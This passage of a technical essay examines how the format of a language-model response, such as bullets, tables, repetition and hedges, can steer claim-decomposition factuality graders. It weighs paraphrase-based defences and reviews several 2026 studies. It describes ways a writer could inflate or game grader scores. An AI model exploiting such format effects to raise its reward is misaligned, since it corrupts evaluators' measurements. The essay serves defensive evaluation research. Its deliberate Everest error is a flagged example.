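- George Mallory may have reached the summit in 1924

It ends with "So people first reached the summit in May 1953", which repeats the date less precisely. The third bullet is wrong, because John Hunt led the expedition. The hedge about Mallory is accurate, since nobody knows whether he reached the top before he died.

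A good blind paraphrase might read: "Climbers first stood on top of Everest on 29 May 1953. They were Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, and Eric Shipton led their expedition. George Mallory may have got to the top in 1924. The first ascent thus came in May 1953."

A good normalized restatement would be a list:

1. People first reached the summit of Everest on 29 May 1953.
2. Edmund Hillary was one of the climbers on the first ascent of Everest.
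3. Tenzing Norgay was one of the climbers on the first ascent of Everest.
4. Eric Shipton led the expedition that made the first ascent of Everest.
5. George Mallory possibly reached the summit of Everest in 1924.

The table assumes that the decomposer extracts every fact from the paraphrase, and that the hedged claim about Mallory passes.

| Feature of the response | After blind paraphrase | After normalized restatement |
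|---|---|---|
| Heading and bullets | Gone | Gone |
| Hedge about Mallory | Kept as "may" | Kept as "possibly" |
| Repeated date | Kept | Merged into the first sentence |
| Wrong leader | Kept | Kept |
| Units | 6 | 5 |
| Factual precision | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The gap grows with more repetition, so a grader that paraphrases still needs a filter for duplicates, such as CORE.

Both defenses preserve the error, as they should. They also preserve true filler, so "Everest is a mountain" would remain a unit in either version. The writer can still hedge, because a faithful rewriter has to keep the hedges. Restatement makes hedging easier to monitor, since a program can count the sentences marked "possibly" and report them separately.

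### Checking the meaning in both directions

A rewrite can be tested for whether everything in it follows from the original, or for whether everything in the original follows from it. Each test misses some changes that the other catches.

| Change in the rewrite | Rewrite follows from original | Original follows from rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Mallory reached the summit" (hedge lost) | No | Yes |
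| "Shipton may have led the expedition" (hedge added) | Yes | No |
| "John Hunt led the expedition" (error repaired) | No | No |
| "Hillary, a beekeeper from New Zealand" (content added) | No | Yes |
| Tenzing missing (fact dropped) | Yes | No |
| Repeated date stated once | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that these checks don't measure the number of units. Two texts can imply each other and still produce different counts.

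Cen and colleagues built a check for whether a reworded false claim is still the same false claim. A trained model extracts the fields from both versions. An entailment model then searches the rewrite for a match to each proposition in the original, while fixed rules compare details such as dates, quantities and words that mean "only". The rewrite passes if it preserves every original proposition.

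The check agreed with expert labels on 87.5% of 400 pairs. It was too lenient, since 19% of the rewrites it approved had changed the claim. Without the step that extracts fields, agreement fell to 69.5%. Many of these rewrites came from prompts meant to mislead a fact-checker, so the error rates on ordinary paraphrases could be lower.

Cen and colleagues deliberately allow added content and label it separately. A grader that rewrites responses can't be as permissive, because every added statement could become a unit. To catch additions, the grader could run the same check again with the two texts swapped.

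Each sentence in a normalized restatement also has to mean the same on its own as it did in context. Metropolitansky and Larson include this condition in their definition of a decontextualized claim.

An average similarity score is a weaker safeguard. *Style over Substance?* used AlignScore to check a version of its papers rewritten to sound more confident, and the score was 0.965 whether or not the comparison included hedges and intensifiers. The average can therefore be high even when confidence has changed, and it doesn't show whether any one response lost an important fact.

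### Comparing several rewrites

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a formal condition for a judge that ignores surface form. If a transformation T preserves the facts and logic of an answer x, then

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where s is the score and E is its expected value. A developer can apply the same condition to the number of units, n, by asking whether E[n(T(x))] = E[n(x)].

To test whether a response's form affects its claim count, a developer could make five paraphrases of the response and run the decomposer several times on each and on the original. Suppose the original gives 12 or 13 claims every time and the paraphrases give 8 or 9. The gap is too large to be chance, but the original's form may have inflated the count, or the paraphrases may have lost facts. The developer has to match the claims between versions to find out which.

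To score the response, the grader can take the median over the paraphrases, so one bad rewrite has little influence. Agreement among the paraphrases is weaker evidence if they all come from one model with one prompt, because a shared tendency, such as joining short sentences, could lower every count. Using models from different developers would make a shared tendency less likely.

The nearest existing test is in *Text2NGAC* (2026), which describes a system that turns written access policies into formal rules about who may do what. The study reworded policies and measured how well the system extracted the rules. The complete system's accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points, but the test had only 38 cases, and the result is compatible with a drop of anywhere from zero to about 20 points.

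That study also shows that a strict comparison can exaggerate the effect of wording. The system copied verbs from the paraphrase, so some correct rules were counted as wrong because they used a synonym. The 7.9-point figure comes from a second scoring, which used a model's judgments and manual review. It accepted synonyms but not changes of person, resource or permission. A test of claim extraction would also need to distinguish synonyms from changes in meaning when it matches claims across paraphrases.

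The *Text2NGAC* result is about how changes in wording affect extraction, and it suggests that paraphrasing can itself cause extraction errors. It doesn't show whether paraphrasing all responses first would make them more comparable.

### Common formats in existing systems

Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, describe a grader at Adobe that they call format-agnostic. It checks answers to questions about live data, such as last week's audience sizes. A program computes the right answer at grading time, and a language model extracts "factoids", or atomic claims, from both that answer and the response. A further step then matches the two sets of factoids one to one.

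They state that extraction returns the same factoids whether the response is prose, a list or a table, and that the scoring is format-agnostic "by construction" because it uses only those factoids. The second point is true of the matching step. But the extractor still processes the response in its original format, so the first point is an assumption that needs a test.

The validation study compares the grader's pass/fail verdicts with those of three experts on 53 cases. The correlation was 0.427 with computed answers and 0.331 with reference answers in ordinary language, where 1 is perfect agreement. Better agreement with experts is useful, but the study doesn't test whether an answer gets the same score as a paragraph and as a table.

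The assumption matters because the scores depend on how many factoids the extractor finds. With F for the number of factoids in the response, G for the number in the reference and M for the number of matches, Tamhane and colleagues define precision as M/F, recall as M/G and accuracy as M/(F + G − M). Suppose the reference has four factoids and a prose answer also yields four, all of which match, so all three measures are 1. If the same answer as a table yields one of those factoids twice, the copy has no reference factoid left to match, and precision and accuracy both fall to 4/5. Repetition therefore lowers these two scores, whereas it raises FActScore, which also depends on the number of units extracted.

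A common format can also favour writers whose responses already resemble it. Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, compared systems that propose research problems. Their own system, SGHA, searches a collection of papers for unresolved patterns and writes up the problems it finds. Before grading, they converted every proposal into a packet with the same fields, including the problem statement, assumptions, risks and remaining ambiguities. They marked any field a system had not produced as "not provided". Five language models then scored each packet as a whole on ten criteria, without knowing which system it came from.

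SGHA averaged 5.99 out of 10 for overall quality, against 4.55 for AI-Scientist-v2, a rival system running on the same model. The largest gap was on stating ambiguities, where SGHA scored 7.61 and AI-Scientist-v2 scored 2.81. SGHA lists ambiguities as part of its normal output, so it could fill in that field of the packet. The gap may be fair, because the criterion rewards stating ambiguities and Gharat and Komiyama chose to evaluate the proposals as each system produced them. But the packet did not make the proposals equal in form, and a pattern of empty fields could help a judge recognise which proposals came from the same system.

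A factuality grader with fixed fields would have to leave empty ones out when it counts claims. For example, if a response mentions no date, "date: not provided" should count as neither a failed claim nor a supported one.

Table conversion is the most developed of these methods. In *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)*, Allu, Sivaprakash and colleagues (2026) prepare company documents for search. A model converts images of the pages to text and writes each table row as one sentence that includes the column names. The prompt forbids merging rows, and a rule-based program converts any table the model leaves unconverted.

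Their rule against merging makes sense because separate sentences keep each combination of details intact. If one insurance plan runs for 16 years with 8 years of payments and another runs for 20 years with 10, the phrase "a Policy Term of 16 or 20 years" doesn't show which payment period belongs to which plan.

In the earlier table of Moon landings, the row for Apollo 14 would become "Apollo 14 landed in February 1971 under the command of Alan Shepard". The sentence still contains two facts, which the decomposer has to separate. With one sentence per row, each row a writer adds still adds a sentence.

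Allu and colleagues tested the converted documents by searching them. Their system's top three results included 74.3% of the relevant passages, compared with 72.6% for a method in which a language model divides the text itself. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of converting tables, and it doesn't measure claim counts.

### Grading rewritten mathematics solutions

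In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting a solution helps a model grade it. They collected 224 students' solutions to 14 high-school exam problems, with expert scores based on a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro, one of four models that graded the solutions, was at least two points off on 28.7% of them, compared with 12.8% of solutions written by language models. When a second person graded 50 of the students' solutions, no score differed from the original by two points or more.

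Mao and colleagues tested whether untidy presentation explained the models' difficulty with students' work. They took 72 solutions whose scores had been at least two points off the expert score and had a model rewrite them in a standard textbook format. This model received the solution but not the problem, and had to standardise the notation, make the wording formal and label the steps while preserving all errors and omissions. After rewriting, 64 of the 72 scores (88.9%) were still at least two points off, and only two matched the expert score exactly.

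Even the eight improvements may overstate the benefit. Every solution in the set had received a bad score, so some would probably have scored better if graded again without any rewriting. Mao and colleagues do not report regrading the original solutions for comparison.

One of their examples suggests why a new format helped so little. In a triangle problem, a student cited the law of cosines and wrote down the side lengths without showing the algebra. The expert gave 9 points out of 14, but Gemini treated the missing work as done and gave all 14. A faithful rewrite would still leave out the algebra, so the judge could give credit for it again.

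The experiment tested grading accuracy, not decomposition. The judge compared the whole solution with a marking scheme that already fixed which steps earned points, so adding labels to the solution could not create extra units. The result is therefore not evidence against rewriting as a way to prevent steering. It does show that a standard format can't make up for a judge's errors about the content.

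The rewriting prompt would need changes before a step-based grader could use it. In its worked example, the rewriter turns one line of calculation into a labelled step and adds the sentence "We now compute." A decomposer could count that sentence as a separate correct step.

### What rewriting can get wrong

The rewriter threatens the score most directly when it corrects an error. If it replaces Shipton with Hunt, the Everest response scores 5/5 instead of 4/5. Withholding the evidence doesn't prevent this, because a capable model has probably learned who led the expedition. In one of Cen and colleagues' examples, a false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dated from 2010 was rewritten with the correct year, 2007.

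*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) extracts claims word for word, so that the checker judges what the response stated and not a "silently corrected" paraphrase. The grader flags a whole response if the source contradicts even one claim, so correcting a single claim during extraction could change the verdict.

Copying a response preserves its errors, but also the writer's phrasing. A grader could combine copying and restating by using the restatement to decide how to split the response into units. Each unit would point to the matching words in the original, and the verifier would judge those words, using the restatement to help understand them. Any error the restatement had corrected would then show up as a disagreement between the two texts.

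*XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, limits rewriting to edits a simple program can make. It removes extra spaces, quotation marks and openings such as "Answer:" before scoring, and avoids putting "hidden intelligence" in the scorer. That is the safer choice for short answers, but a simple program can't supply the missing verb in a bullet or recognise a claim repeated in different words.

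An extraction prompt can be designed to remove hedges. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a study of training against false claims, uses a prompt in which the model must keep claims exactly as stated, even if they look wrong. For wording such as "may be", however, the model must extract the underlying factual association, provided that sources or common knowledge support it. Such a rule can turn a cautious statement into a plain one before the verifier receives it, and a hedged falsehood might produce no claim at all.

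Merging claims can also lower the score. If the restatement combined the claims about Hillary, Tenzing and Shipton in one sentence, precision would fall from 4/5 to 2/3. That sentence would pass both meaning checks, so the grader needs a separate rule limiting each unit to one proposition.

The amount of extra computation depends mainly on the number of rewrites. If a training method samples 16 responses to each question and the grader makes three paraphrases of each, it needs 48 rewrites, 48 decompositions instead of 16, and 96 meaning checks. A single restatement of each response needs 16 rewrites and 32 checks, with no separate decomposition because the rewriting replaces it. Developers could paraphrase only during occasional audits, but most of the model's rewards in training would still be based on responses that had not been paraphrased.

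The form of the response can also affect the rewrite. A model will probably turn six bullets into about six sentences, but it may write only two if the same facts come in one long sentence. Rewriting sentence by sentence, as *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* does, preserves even more of the original structure. The paper's length rule makes the sentences more uniform, but a fact spread over three sentences in the response still takes up three in the rewrite.

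Removing the layout before rewriting takes away the most obvious cues about where to split, and rewriting whole passages lets the model join points the writer separated. A grader could also restate the content from a blind paraphrase instead of the original, although each extra rewrite might drop a hedge or correct an error. The original structure can still survive both stages through the wording. For example, "There are three separate reasons" may lead the model to list three reasons even if two of them are the same.
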